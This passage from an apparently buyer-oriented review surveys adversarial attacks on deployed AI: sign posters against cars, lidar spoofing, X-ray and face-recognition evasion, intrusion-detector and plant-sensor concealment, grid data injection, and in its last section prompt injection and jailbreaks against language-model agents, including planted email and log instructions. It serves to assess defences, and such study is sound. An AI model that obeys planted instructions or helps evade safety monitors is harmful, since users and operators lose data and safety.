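The low speed probably helped the cars resist the attack. At 5 mph a car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres, against two seconds at 34 mph, so the attack had to keep working for more than six times as long. Hiding attacks might do better at road speed. The study didn't cover rain, dusk or dirty lenses, which could shift the results in either direction.

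The choice of attacks also favoured the cars. The attacks were between two and six years old, and nobody had adapted them to the cars being tested. A determined attacker could rent the same model as the target and keep changing the pattern until it worked. The drives covered only hiding attacks, which memory makes harder.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because it counts every vehicle sold by five brands, while they tested one model from each of four brands and their results differed sharply from car to car.

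### A newer attack on two production cars

Ma and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, tested their false-sign posters on two production cars from leading brands. They tried to make one car display a 5 km/h speed limit and the other a "Children Crossing" warning. On a sunny afternoon, they placed the posters in front of the car or to its side and drove past ten times in each arrangement. They moved the car away between drives so that the previous result would not carry over. The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of the drives. As in the earlier study, the researchers had designed the attack on a public detector, without access to the cars' software.

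One study created false signs and the other hid real ones, so the gap between 97% and 6.67% doesn't show that attacks became fifteen times better in a year. Memory alone could explain much of the difference. Even the stop-sign poster at night, which worked in 47.8% of frames, would have a more than 99% chance of working at least once in ten independent moments.

The new posters are better at fooling models they were not designed against. In a digital comparison, SIB's false stop sign fooled the detector used to design it 98.6% of the time, but fooled seven others only 0.5% to 20.4% of the time. The new one fooled each of the eight at least 42% of the time. For a buyer, this means a product can pass a test that uses attacks from 2022 and fail one that uses attacks from 2025.

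This study covered only two cars and two types of sign, and the drives took place in good light. An attack counted as successful if the car displayed a wrong sign, and neither study measured whether a production car would brake. Ma and colleagues examined braking only in simulation, where their poster made the vehicle stop in all ten runs. The older attacks never made it stop, because the detector recognised them too late to affect the vehicle's decision.

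People may also notice the posters. Of 121 volunteers, only 21% thought the picture showed a real sign, and only 41% thought it was something they might see in daily life. A strange poster could stay up for weeks beside a public road, but a guard at the gate of a power station would probably take it down the same day.

### False points and missing pedestrians in lidar

Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. The measurements form a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of thousands of points. An attacker can fire laser pulses at the sensor to create false points or remove real ones. This attack doesn't rely on a printed pattern that fades with distance, but the attacker has to aim at a small target and, for some attacks, match the sensor's timing very closely.

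Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, studied nine lidar models in stationary tests. Using better optics and electronics than earlier researchers, they put more than 6,000 false points into the readings of an older sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16, compared with about 200 in earlier work. A car close ahead produces about 2,000 points, so an attacker could now fake a complete car. A detector that reports this car is processing false data correctly, so making the model more robust to small changes wouldn't help.

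The VLP-16 was also the only sensor on which they could draw a chosen shape. Most newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, and some send pulses in a recognisable pattern, called a fingerprint. Manufacturers added both features to stop lidars from interfering with one another, but they also get in an attacker's way. An error of Δt in the timing moves a false point by

c × Δt / 2

where c is the speed of light. One sensor varied the interval between pulses by up to 0.3 microseconds, enough to move a point by 45 metres.

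Sato and colleagues then simulated how such errors would affect a fake car. The fake fooled detectors at least 88% of the time without varied timing, but with it the average success rate was at most 34% for most detectors. Fingerprints as simple as today's reduced success by only about 3%. Varied timing gave almost no protection to one detector design when it was trained on either of two datasets, and those versions would report a car from as few as ten points. An operator who buys a newer sensor therefore still has to test it together with the detector.

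Hiding an object from lidar takes less precision than making a false one appear. The attacker can flood the sensor with rapid pulses, which scatter the real points at random even if the sensor varies the timing of its own pulses. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of this attack on a moving car. Earlier experiments had used targets that were stationary or moving at no more than 5 km/h.

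On a private road, a human driver approached a pedestrian who stood two metres to the side of the lane. The car carried a newer lidar on its roof, and the attack equipment tracked it from up to 110 metres away. The researchers made four runs at each of six speeds. At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. A car at that speed needs those 20 metres just to brake, and a reaction delay of half a second would add about 8 metres. Higher speed didn't weaken the attack. The detector missed the pedestrian only when about 95% of the person's lidar points had disappeared.

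Attacking a second lidar, which used fingerprints, required a more elaborate method that exploited some knowledge of the sensor's scanning. At 60 km/h, this attack hid the pedestrian completely at distances of more than 40 metres. Between 20 and 30 metres the reported success rate was 50%, but the detector was unreliable at that range and found the pedestrian only 49% of the time even without an attack. The short-range figures are therefore weak evidence of the attack's effectiveness.

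The researchers tested whether the attack could cause a collision, using a small vehicle controlled by Autoware.ai, an open-source self-driving system. The vehicle normally stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car, but when attacked at 5 km/h, it drove into the car. In another trial, at 15 km/h, a false wall made the vehicle stop for as long as the attack lasted.

This is the most complete demonstration in these studies, but it used an older lidar at walking pace. The 60 km/h trial used newer sensors, but a person was driving. The researchers couldn't test a self-driving system at high speed because their site was too small, so the evidence for a high-speed crash combines two separate experiments. The road was also straight and flat, and the attackers knew the sensor's height in advance.

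Other sensors could stop an attack on lidar from succeeding. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, describes how a hidden object can lead to a collision when vehicles rely mainly on lidar in combining their sensor data. Even then, the attack has to continue with few interruptions. A site with a separate camera or radar would be harder to attack this way, provided its software doesn't simply default to the lidar when the sensors disagree.

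Vehicles also use lidar to work out where they are, by comparing their surroundings with a map. In real-world trials on ground vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, in three popular positioning algorithms. Older attacks often fail in city streets and indoors, where the sensor has many features to match. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that works better in those places. It also describes a defence that uses motion sensors most such vehicles already carry. If the lidar indicates a sudden sideways jump that the motion sensors did not detect, the vehicle can reject the lidar's position.

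There is no equally simple way to recover a hidden pedestrian. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that flooding leaves a point cloud of almost random noise, with too little structure to rebuild the scene, and proposes working from the sensor's fuller raw signal. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues point out that this kind of noise should be easy to recognise. A vehicle could therefore detect the attack but still be unable to see its surroundings, so it needs a fallback, such as slowing down.

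### Metal objects in X-ray baggage images

An X-ray image shows an object's shape and material but almost nothing of its surface colour or texture, so a printed pattern would not show up. *X-Adv* (2023) therefore used small metal objects whose shape and position the researchers had computed to mislead a detector. The objects covered about 2% of the image and lay beside the prohibited item, so they didn't work by hiding it.

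The researchers first added the objects digitally to real X-ray images of bags containing knives and scissors. They tested four detectors, two of them designed for baggage screening. The table shows mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds more of the items and gives fewer false alarms.

| Detector | No added object | Ordinary metal object | Computed metal object |
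|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 72.2 | 61.5 | 19.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 64.9 | 53.1 | 23.3 |
| DOAM (baggage) | 74.0 | 67.8 | 23.1 |
| LIM (baggage) | 73.1 | 66.4 | 22.5 |

The ordinary metal object, used as a control, lowered the detectors' performance by 6 to 12 points, so extra clutter explains only a small part of the drop under attack.

A buyer who asked only for an average would also miss large differences between items. With DOAM, the score for straight knives fell from 40.9 to 4.1, while the score for scissors fell from 95.7 to 64.8. The detector was poor at finding straight knives even without an attack.

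These figures come from white-box attacks. To test the attack physically, the researchers also printed 16 of the objects in iron, packed them in boxes with ordinary belongings and took 80 images with a commercial scanner of a type common in stations and airports.

*X-Adv* ran the scanner's images through research detectors because the vendor keeps its own detection software secret. It is therefore a field test of the scanner but not of the complete product an airport buys, and it doesn't measure whether an officer would notice an odd piece of iron beside a laptop. The attack also assumed a single view from above. An object that misleads a detector from that direction may look ordinary in the other views of a CT scan. To find out how its own equipment would perform, an airport needs the vendor's cooperation or a contract that allows independent tests.

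### Disguises against surveillance cameras and face recognition

A printed pattern worn to avoid a surveillance camera becomes less effective for the same reasons as the roadside poster, and also because clothes fold, arms cover part of the pattern, and the wearer turns away from the camera. The 2026 trial with volunteers showed that an attack can still work despite some of these effects, but it measured only detection in camera images, not whether the wearer could cross a guarded site unnoticed.

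An intruder's chance of staying hidden also falls with each additional moment in view. If one clear detection is enough to raise an alarm, a pattern that works at 90% of moments has a 35% chance of working through ten of them. With three cameras and ten moments at each, the chance is 0.9^30, or about 4%. These figures again assume independence. Three cameras that run the same model may share its weakness, so a site would gain more from adding a thermal camera or radar than from adding another camera running that model.

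Conditions are easier for an attacker at a face recognition gate. The traveller stands close to the camera, faces it and holds still in good light, so distance and angle do little to weaken a disguise. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) includes a well-known example, specially designed eyeglasses, in its survey of attacks on cameras. The glasses might stop the system from recognising the wearer or make it accept the wearer as someone else. At an airport gate, a failure to recognise the traveller usually leads to a manual check, while a false match could let the wrong person through, so a test should report the two rates separately. Laboratories already test for masks and for photographs held up to the camera, under standards that a later section describes.

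ID.me's count covers attempts to fool online face checks, where the attacker was alone with a camera and could start again. At a staffed gate, an officer can see the traveller and ask them to take off their glasses.

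## Attacks on network monitors and plant sensor data

A network monitor usually receives only a table of numbers that other software has calculated from the traffic, such as the number and size of packets in a connection. A researcher with a copy of the table can change any number in it, but a real attacker has to send traffic that produces the new numbers and still carries out the attack. Similarly, disguised malware must still run, and forged readings from a water plant must be physically plausible and consistent with one another.

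### Changing the numbers and changing the traffic

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) names the two places where an attack can happen. They are the problem space, which contains real objects such as programs or network traffic, and the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers, called features, that a model receives. A function φ turns an object z into its features, x = φ(z).

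For images, the two spaces are almost the same, because an attacker who edits a pixel also edits a feature. For software and network traffic, φ usually can't be inverted, so a gradient search may find feature values that would fool the model without showing the attacker how to build a program or traffic that has them.

Suppose a monitor describes each flow (the packets two computers exchange in one connection) by four features. An attacker's flow has ten 600-byte packets sent over two seconds, and a search finds that the flow would look harmless if its average packet size were 700 bytes.

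| Feature | Original flow | Average changed in the table only | 100 bytes of padding added to each packet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total bytes | 6,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| Average packet size | 600 | 700 | 700 |
| Bytes per second | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,500 |

The flow in the third column can't exist, because ten packets with an average of 700 bytes contain 7,000 bytes. Padding is a realistic alternative, and *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (2024) uses it as an example of an attack in the problem space. But padding also raises the total and the byte rate. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unintended changes side-effect features. If δ is the change the attacker wanted and η the side effects, the model receives

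x + δ + η.

The side effects may help or harm the attack. Here, the higher byte rate might itself trigger an alarm.

Pierazzi and colleagues want anyone designing such an attack to specify which changes the attacker can make, what the object must still be able to do, whether the altered object would look normal to a person, and whether routine processing would remove the change. These conditions make an attack harder but not impossible. They tested this on DREBIN, a detector of malicious Android apps, and on a version hardened against attack. They copied working code from harmless apps into malicious ones and removed nothing, so that the malicious part would still work. With full knowledge of both detectors, they were able to evade them in a few minutes per app on average.

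### How much realistic limits protect an intrusion detector

Many published attacks on intrusion detectors ignore these limits. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (Grini, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters by running seven standard attacks on a neural network trained on NSL-KDD, an established set of labelled network connections, and then discarding every altered record that broke basic rules. For instance, a connection must use exactly one protocol, and its service must run over that protocol.

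For the worst attack method, 80.3% of the altered records were invalid. For most methods, discarding invalid records reduced the measured severity of the attacks by 52% to 99.8%. PGD, the standard method for images, did badly because it changes every feature at once. Against one type of network, PGD and three other methods produced no valid records.

These figures probably overstate the protection, because the filter was applied to attacks that were not designed to follow the rules. An adaptive attacker would search only among valid records. Sheatsley and colleagues had earlier built network rules into the attack and found that the rules did not significantly improve robustness, as *NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) reports. The two results are compatible, because most attacks designed without the rules in mind break them, but an attacker who takes the rules into account can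 often find an attack that follows them and still works.

The NetDiffuser attack changes only features that are fairly independent of the others and uses a generative model to keep the values natural. Across three data sets, its success rate was up to 29.93% higher than that of standard attacks. However, it produces feature values rather than packets.

An altered traffic record can pass every validity check and still describe traffic that nobody could send. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) corrects its altered flows to remove impossible values such as negative byte counts, but acknowledges that a real attacker might not be able to produce the corrected flows either. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) changes only 42 features that an attacker controls, such as the size and timing of outgoing packets, and treats doubling a typical feature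 as about the most an attacker could plausibly do. Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, apply no such rules when they alter features, so they present their results as weaknesses of the model and not as proof of workable attacks. Buyers should check whether a vendor's test report distinguishes between the two.

### An attack that changes only packet timing

More convincing evidence comes from attacks that manipulate packets. Many monitors divide time into short windows and calculate features for each one. An attacker who sends some packets slightly earlier or later can move them into a neighbouring window, which changes the features of both windows without changing the packets' contents. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) tested this on recorded traffic from two industrial test networks, ToN-IoT and DataSense. The attacker needs no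 access to the model and sends it no trial inputs.

They shifted packets by up to one second, regrouped them into two-second windows and recalculated all the features. The table shows the share of previously detected attack windows that the monitor then missed.

| Type of attack traffic | Random forest | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataSense, denial of service from many machines | 86.7% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
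| DataSense, malware | 10.4% | 27.8% | 9.8% |
| ToN-IoT, backdoor | 22.5% | 23.5% | 17.0% |
| ToN-IoT, ransomware | 6.1% | 40.7% | 5.6% |
| ToN-IoT, denial of service from many machines | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The highest and lowest rates both come from attacks labeled "denial of service". The DataSense version of the attack holds connections open with slow, sparse traffic, so moving a few packets changes a window greatly. Averaging over all attack types would hide this difference, and testing on ToN-IoT alone would have missed the worst weakness.

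Some of the attack's success on sparse traffic came from emptying windows of all records. A more robust model wouldn't help in those cases because the monitor has nothing to classify, but software that detects gaps might. The neural network's rate on ransomware had a standard deviation of 19 points across runs. Ennaji and colleagues edited timestamps in recordings, so they didn't check whether each attack would still work on a live network with the new timing.

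### How a plant detector notices impossible readings

An attacker targeting a plant may want to hide a physical change, such as a tank about to overflow. Operators have few recordings of real attacks, so many plant detectors are trained only on data from normal operation. A common design is the autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its own input. After training on normal data, it reproduces normal combinations of readings well and unusual ones badly.

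For n sensors, let rᵢ be the reading from sensor i and vᵢ the network's reconstruction. The detector calculates

error = (1/n) × Σᵢ (rᵢ − vᵢ)²

and raises an alarm if the error stays above a threshold. Suppose a pump reports that it is running (1 on a 0-to-1 scale) while the pipe beside it reports a flow of only 0.1. If the network has learned that a running pump goes with a flow of about 0.9, it may reconstruct the pair as 1 and 0.9. The error is then (0² + 0.8²)/2 = 0.32, far more than for normal readings. Each value is possible alone, but the combination isn't.

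An attacker can try to bring the reconstruction error back down by sending the detector false readings. This is called a concealment attack. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) tested three ways of doing this on two water distribution systems. BATADAL is a simulated network with 43 sensors, and WADI is a physical test bed in Singapore, from which they used 82 sensors.

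The simplest method replays readings recorded on a normal day. The white-box method searches for readings that give a low error. In the black-box method, the attacker knows only the general type of detector. The attacker trains a separate autoencoder on intercepted normal readings and uses it to make abnormal readings look normal. The table shows the share of attacked time steps that the detector flagged, so a lower figure is better for the attacker.

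| Sensors the attacker controls | No concealment | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, all 43 | 60% | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| BATADAL, those on one controller | 60% | 36% | 34% | 34% |
| WADI, all 82 | 68% | 7% | 7% | 31% |
| WADI, those on one controller | 68% | 64% | 12% | 36% |

An attacker who controls every sensor needs no machine learning and can replay yesterday's readings, which are consistent with one another. If the attacker controls only some sensors, the replayed readings can contradict the genuine ones. On WADI, replay through one controller hid almost none of the attack, while the white-box method hid most of it. The white-box attacker reduced detection from 68% to 12% with control of only four well-chosen sensors out of 82.

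Whether a replay attack evades detection depends on which sensors the attacker controls and how closely the other sensors depend on them. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the sensors, which is too general. On the BATADAL dataset, replaying readings from a smaller set of influential sensors increased the number of alarms, but replaying readings from the sensors on one controller reduced detection from 60% to 36%. Each plant would therefore have to test its own layout.

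The researchers also ran the detector live on WADI while they manipulated the plant in five ways. The detector caught four of the five manipulations when they were not concealed, and none when either the white-box or the black-box method was used to hide them. The black-box method computed each set of false readings in about five milliseconds, which is fast enough for a working plant. However, the attacker controlled every sensor in these trials, and the researchers simulated the step in which an intruder replaces the readings.

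All of this assumes an attacker who is already inside the plant's network. Erba and colleagues point out that authenticating every sensor signal would eventually block such attacks at the process level, though it would somewhat impair normal operation. Many plants have decades-old devices that can't authenticate their signals.

### Later work on plants and the value of a second view

Much of the later research uses SWaT, a water treatment test bed. Its main data set covers seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks, according to *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025). Researchers have used gradients and generative models to hide attacks on SWaT and WADI, but *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) notes that many of these studies adapt a limited number of known attacks to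 specific detectors. The resulting success rates don't cover other ways to damage a plant.

Some attacks send one false value to the controller and a different value to the detector. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) includes such attacks in its tests on SWaT, a water treatment testbed. A false tank level can make the controller drain the tank too far while the supervisory records look normal, but the control-level traffic contains the manipulated value. A monitor that reads both could detect the mismatch, unless the attacker can also change the control-level data it receives.

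### False data in power grids

Grid operators can't measure everything, so software estimates the state of the grid from more readings than it strictly needs. In the simplest model, the readings z depend on the state x through a known matrix H, plus a small measurement error e:

z = Hx + e.

The software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings z, then checks the residual ‖z − Hx̂‖, which measures how far the readings are from the values the estimate predicts. A faulty meter usually disagrees with the others and makes the residual large.

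In a false data injection attack, the attacker adds a vector a to the readings. Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed that the residual check fails completely if a = Hc for some vector c. The best-fitting estimate then moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

‖(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖,

exactly what it was before the attack.

Suppose two power lines carry 50 and 30 megawatts into a substation. Meters 1 and 2 measure the lines, and meter 3 measures their total, 80. If an attacker changes only meter 1, to 60, the readings contradict each other, since 60 + 30 isn't 80. If the attacker also changes meter 3 to 90, the readings are consistent but false. Here c is (10, 0) and Hc is (10, 0, 10).

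Securing meters 1 and 2 would rule out every attack of this form in the example. Securing only meter 3 would not, because the attacker could still raise meter 1 by 10 and lower meter 2 by 10. Keeping H secret gives limited protection, since *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* (2026) cites several "blind" attacks that use past measurements instead of a full model of the grid. The equations above are exact only for the linear model. Full alternating-current models are non-linear, so an attacker needs a corresponding non-linear calculation.

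Learned detectors can catch some injections that pass the residual check, because consistent readings may still form an unusual pattern. But Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025) explain in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* that an attacker can fool these detectors too, by adding a further change that hides the injection. If that change also has the form Hc′, the total is H(c + c′), which still passes the residual check, so the attacker can keep adjusting the injection to fool the detector.

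Chen and colleagues propose using a pool of neural networks instead of a single fixed one, so that an attack designed for one is likely to fail on others. In simulations on standard test grids, the pool detected these attacks with up to 94.2% accuracy. Combining it with a defence based on the physics of the grid raised accuracy above 99%. A buyer would still want an adaptive test using injections designed to fool every network in the pool.

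### Do real attackers use these methods?

Many of the attacks above require mathematics, inside knowledge or both. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that criminals seldom use such attacks because simpler methods work. Their main evidence is the phishing study mentioned in the background section. The detector in that study compares images of web pages with known logos and login forms. In July 2022 it was uncertain about 9,174 pages, and the 100 altered pages came from that group.

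Attackers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 of the 100 pages, blurred the logo on 23, and cropped it on 20. Another 13 pages had no logo. Phishers have used such tricks for decades, since long before anyone computed an adversarial image. The researchers also searched a public database of more than 1,600 AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

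Of 88 papers on adversarial attacks and defences at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 63% used images and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Real systems also have more layers of defence than the models in most papers. Facebook's spam defences, for example, check for automated behaviour, fake accounts and suspicious activity before a model examines the content, and a spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked them.

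But analysts in the phishing study received only the pages that the detector was unsure about. A page that fooled the detector completely would have received a confident "harmless" score, and nobody would have looked at it. The study therefore describes attacks that partly worked and can't show how the most successful ones were made. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that investigators can rarely tell whether an attacker computed a change or guessed well. They answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" when they asked in a 2023 talk whether real attackers compute gradients.

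Reports may also be rare because a successful evasion raises no alarm, and a company that discovers one may not publish it. Few plants may have had a learned detector to attack, given the doubts Crichton and colleagues raised about reported AI uses.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. It adds that outsiders normally can't see the detector's parameters or send it queries. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is especially impractical when operators keep retraining the model, since an attack may stop working after an update. However, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker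 without gradients could still search at random, much as Square Attack does with images.

### Documented cases and what they imply for a buyer

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris examined eight cases that others had described as real or practical attacks. They found that several were academic exercises, or that an attacker could have reached the same goal more easily. One of the more serious cases involved the antivirus product Cylance. People who reverse-engineered it found a list it used to avoid false alarms. By adding text from that list to malicious files, they could make Cylance classify the files as harmless. Raff and colleagues place this among attacks that outsiders disclosed to the vendor and that criminals may or may not have used.

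They conclude that robust models are most useful when attackers have stolen the model or its data, or can study the model in a product they have bought. Otherwise they favour measures such as restricting access and checking a random sample of decisions. Part of their reasoning is that a robust model can make more errors than it prevents. If an ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks and all errors are equally harmful, even a perfectly robust model is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Bunzel found an average loss of 7.6 points for image models.

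The assumption of equal costs rarely holds in infrastructure. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, and a difference that large would justify giving up much more accuracy. Their exception for products that attackers can study also covers many security systems, since a determined group could buy the same intrusion detector its target uses.

The best-known concealment attack on a plant is Stuxnet, which slowed the centrifuges at a nuclear site and sent out false readings to hide the change, as Erba and colleagues describe. It predates the learned detectors in these studies, so it isn't evidence that anyone has fooled one, but it shows that some attackers will forge sensor data to protect an expensive operation. An intruder who has spent months getting into a plant's network may have only one chance, and so has more reason to perfect the attack than a phisher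 with thousands of pages online has to perfect any one page. Every test should therefore include simple attacks such as replay, padding and delayed packets, and a plant that expects a well-funded attacker also needs white-box tests of its own detector and sensor layout.

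## Attacks through query access and text prompts

Many AI systems answer inputs sent over a network, so people can study them without seeing the model's parameters or standing in front of a sensor. A classifier service might accept a photo and return the label "weapon" with a confidence score of 0.93, while a language-model assistant accepts and returns text. The operator of a classifier can make attacks much harder than they are in a laboratory by restricting what each reply reveals. The usual tests of language-model assistants tend to make them look safer than they are.

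### How an attacker learns from replies alone

An attacker who can send enough queries can use confidence scores to estimate the gradient. Let s(x) be the score for "weapon" on image x. The attacker raises one pixel value by a small amount h, sends the image again and calculates

slope = (s(x + h·eᵢ) − s(x)) / h

where eᵢ is 1 for pixel value i and 0 for all the others. Repeating this for every pixel value gives an estimate of the gradient, which a white-box attacker can compute directly. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so one estimate takes 3,073 queries, and an ordinary photograph would take far more. Square Attack needs fewer queries because it skips the estimate.

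A service can slow an attacker down by withholding the score and returning only the label. A score with four decimal places has about 10,000 possible values and can carry about 13 bits of information, while a choice between two labels carries at most one. Most small changes to an image don't change the label, so the attacker learns very little from them. But decision-based attacks can still succeed, because they need only the label. They start from an image that the classifier already accepts and move it step by step towards the image the attacker wants to get through, checking along the way that the classifier still accepts it.

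### What a working service takes away

Researchers used to measure the cost of such an attack by its total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, pointed out that some queries cost the attacker much more than others. If a service recognises an image as prohibited, it may slow the account down or suspend it. For an attack with N queries, of which the service flags F, the cost is

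N × (price of a query) + F × (cost of a flagged query).

Suppose an attacker has a series of 1,000 images that change gradually from harmless to prohibited, and wants to find the point where the classifier's output changes. Testing the middle image and repeatedly halving the range takes about ten queries, but the service flags about five of them. Starting at the harmless end and testing each image in order takes about 500 queries on average, but the service flags only one. If each query costs a tenth of a cent and each flagged query costs another $1 because the attacker needs a new account, halving costs about $5.01, while testing in order costs only about $1.50 despite using fifty times as many queries.

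Debenedetti and colleagues found that existing decision-based attacks send so many flagged queries that they would probably fail against a real security service. They designed attacks that reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Some needed only moderately more queries in total, while others needed many more.

Even the largest of these reductions may leave an attacker with a lot of work. If an attack produces 5,000 flagged queries and the service closes an account after ten, the attacker needs 500 accounts. Cutting the flagged queries by a factor of 7.3 lowers that to 69. Opening 69 accounts is easy if anyone can register with an email address, but very hard if the service checks each customer's identity.

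Query limits protect only the copy of the model that the operator controls. An attacker who buys the same product can query it privately, without limits or alarms, and then use the resulting attack on the real target. A buyer should therefore find out who else can get the product and whether the vendor lets customers see the model's scores.

A transfer attack also avoids most queries, because the attacker develops it on a substitute model. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao et al., 2022) tested such attacks on commercial image-recognition services, including those of Amazon, Google and Alibaba. Simple substitute models did not reliably produce attacks that transferred better, although laboratory studies had suggested they would, and no single type of model was best. Both the services and the attacks have changed since 2022, so the study is weak evidence of today's success rates. But it supports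 the conclusion from the car tests that results from research models are a poor guide to which attack will work on a commercial product.

### Why language models follow instructions in their data

A language model receives the developer's rules, the operator's question and any related documents as one sequence of text, so it may follow instructions contained in a document. Database software avoids a similar problem because programmers can send it commands and data separately. Developers of language models mark where each part of the text comes from and train the model to prioritize the operator's instructions, but training only makes the model more likely to do so.

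Suppose a shift supervisor asks an assistant to summarise ten maintenance tickets, and one ticket includes a request to write the summary in rhyme. If the summary rhymes, the model has treated part of its data as an instruction. Someone writing a ticket could use the same weakness to make the assistant leave a fault out of the summary.

Prompt injection is direct when the attacker is the person using the assistant, such as a contractor who tries to talk it into revealing another site's access procedures. It is indirect when the attacker places instructions in something the model will read later, such as a ticket, a manual or a web page. An indirect attacker doesn't need an account. Security logs are especially exposed because they record some text that outsiders choose, such as the name a program sends to identify itself when it connects. An intruder may therefore be able to plant instructions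 for an assistant that analysts use to search those logs for intrusions.

The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, gives the example of an email with hidden instructions for an assistant to forward a month of internal messages. The attacker doesn't need to choose a victim and can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

*Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, still ranks prompt injection as the greatest risk to language-model applications, although it has led to few recorded incidents. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak data without any action by the user. It also gives OpenAI's figures for its GPT-6 Sol model, which resisted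 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. If each indirect attempt has a 2.87% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 25%.

### Why fixed tests make assistants look safer

The model receives a sentence in a ticket exactly as the attacker wrote it, so text attacks avoid most of the effects that weaken a printed pattern outdoors. Attackers can also revise text easily. A test that uses a fixed set of old attacks does not account for these revisions, and it may even measure how well the developer has trained the model to recognise those attacks.

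*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) retested twelve defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers designed new attacks for each defence, using gradients, random search, reinforcement learning and human testers. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The researchers had more knowledge and more tries than many real attackers would have, so the 90% figure doesn't predict how often attacks would succeed against a working system. But the original rates near zero were no evidence that the defences would hold against an attacker who studied them.

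Updating a test can also change a model's result. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, attackers given 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Gray Swan then updated the benchmark with attacks from newer competitions, and Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model. Other parts of the test may have changed too, but a buyer who relied on the older figure would have expected fewer than half as many successful attacks as the updated test found.

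Adding more attacks doesn't help if they are nearly all alike. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain many copies of one attack. A thousand rewordings of one trick may reveal little more than a single trial, so a vendor's report should give the number of distinct methods as well as the number of attempts.

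### What happened when the public attacked AI agents

Competitions avoid part of this problem by paying people to find new attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which participants tried to make 22 AI agents break their rules in 44 realistic scenarios. The agents were language models that could use tools, for example to look up records or send messages. In one successful attack, a user got an AI medical assistant to disclose another patient's records.

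Participants in a competition to attack AI agents made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000, or about 3%, succeeded. The organisers then ran the most effective attacks on 19 models. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 tries. Larger and more capable models were not reliably more robust, so a buyer can't assume that a more capable model will be safer.

A follow-up competition covered only indirect attacks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models, in 41 scenarios that involved tools, coding or control of a computer screen. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the reply to the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for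 Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

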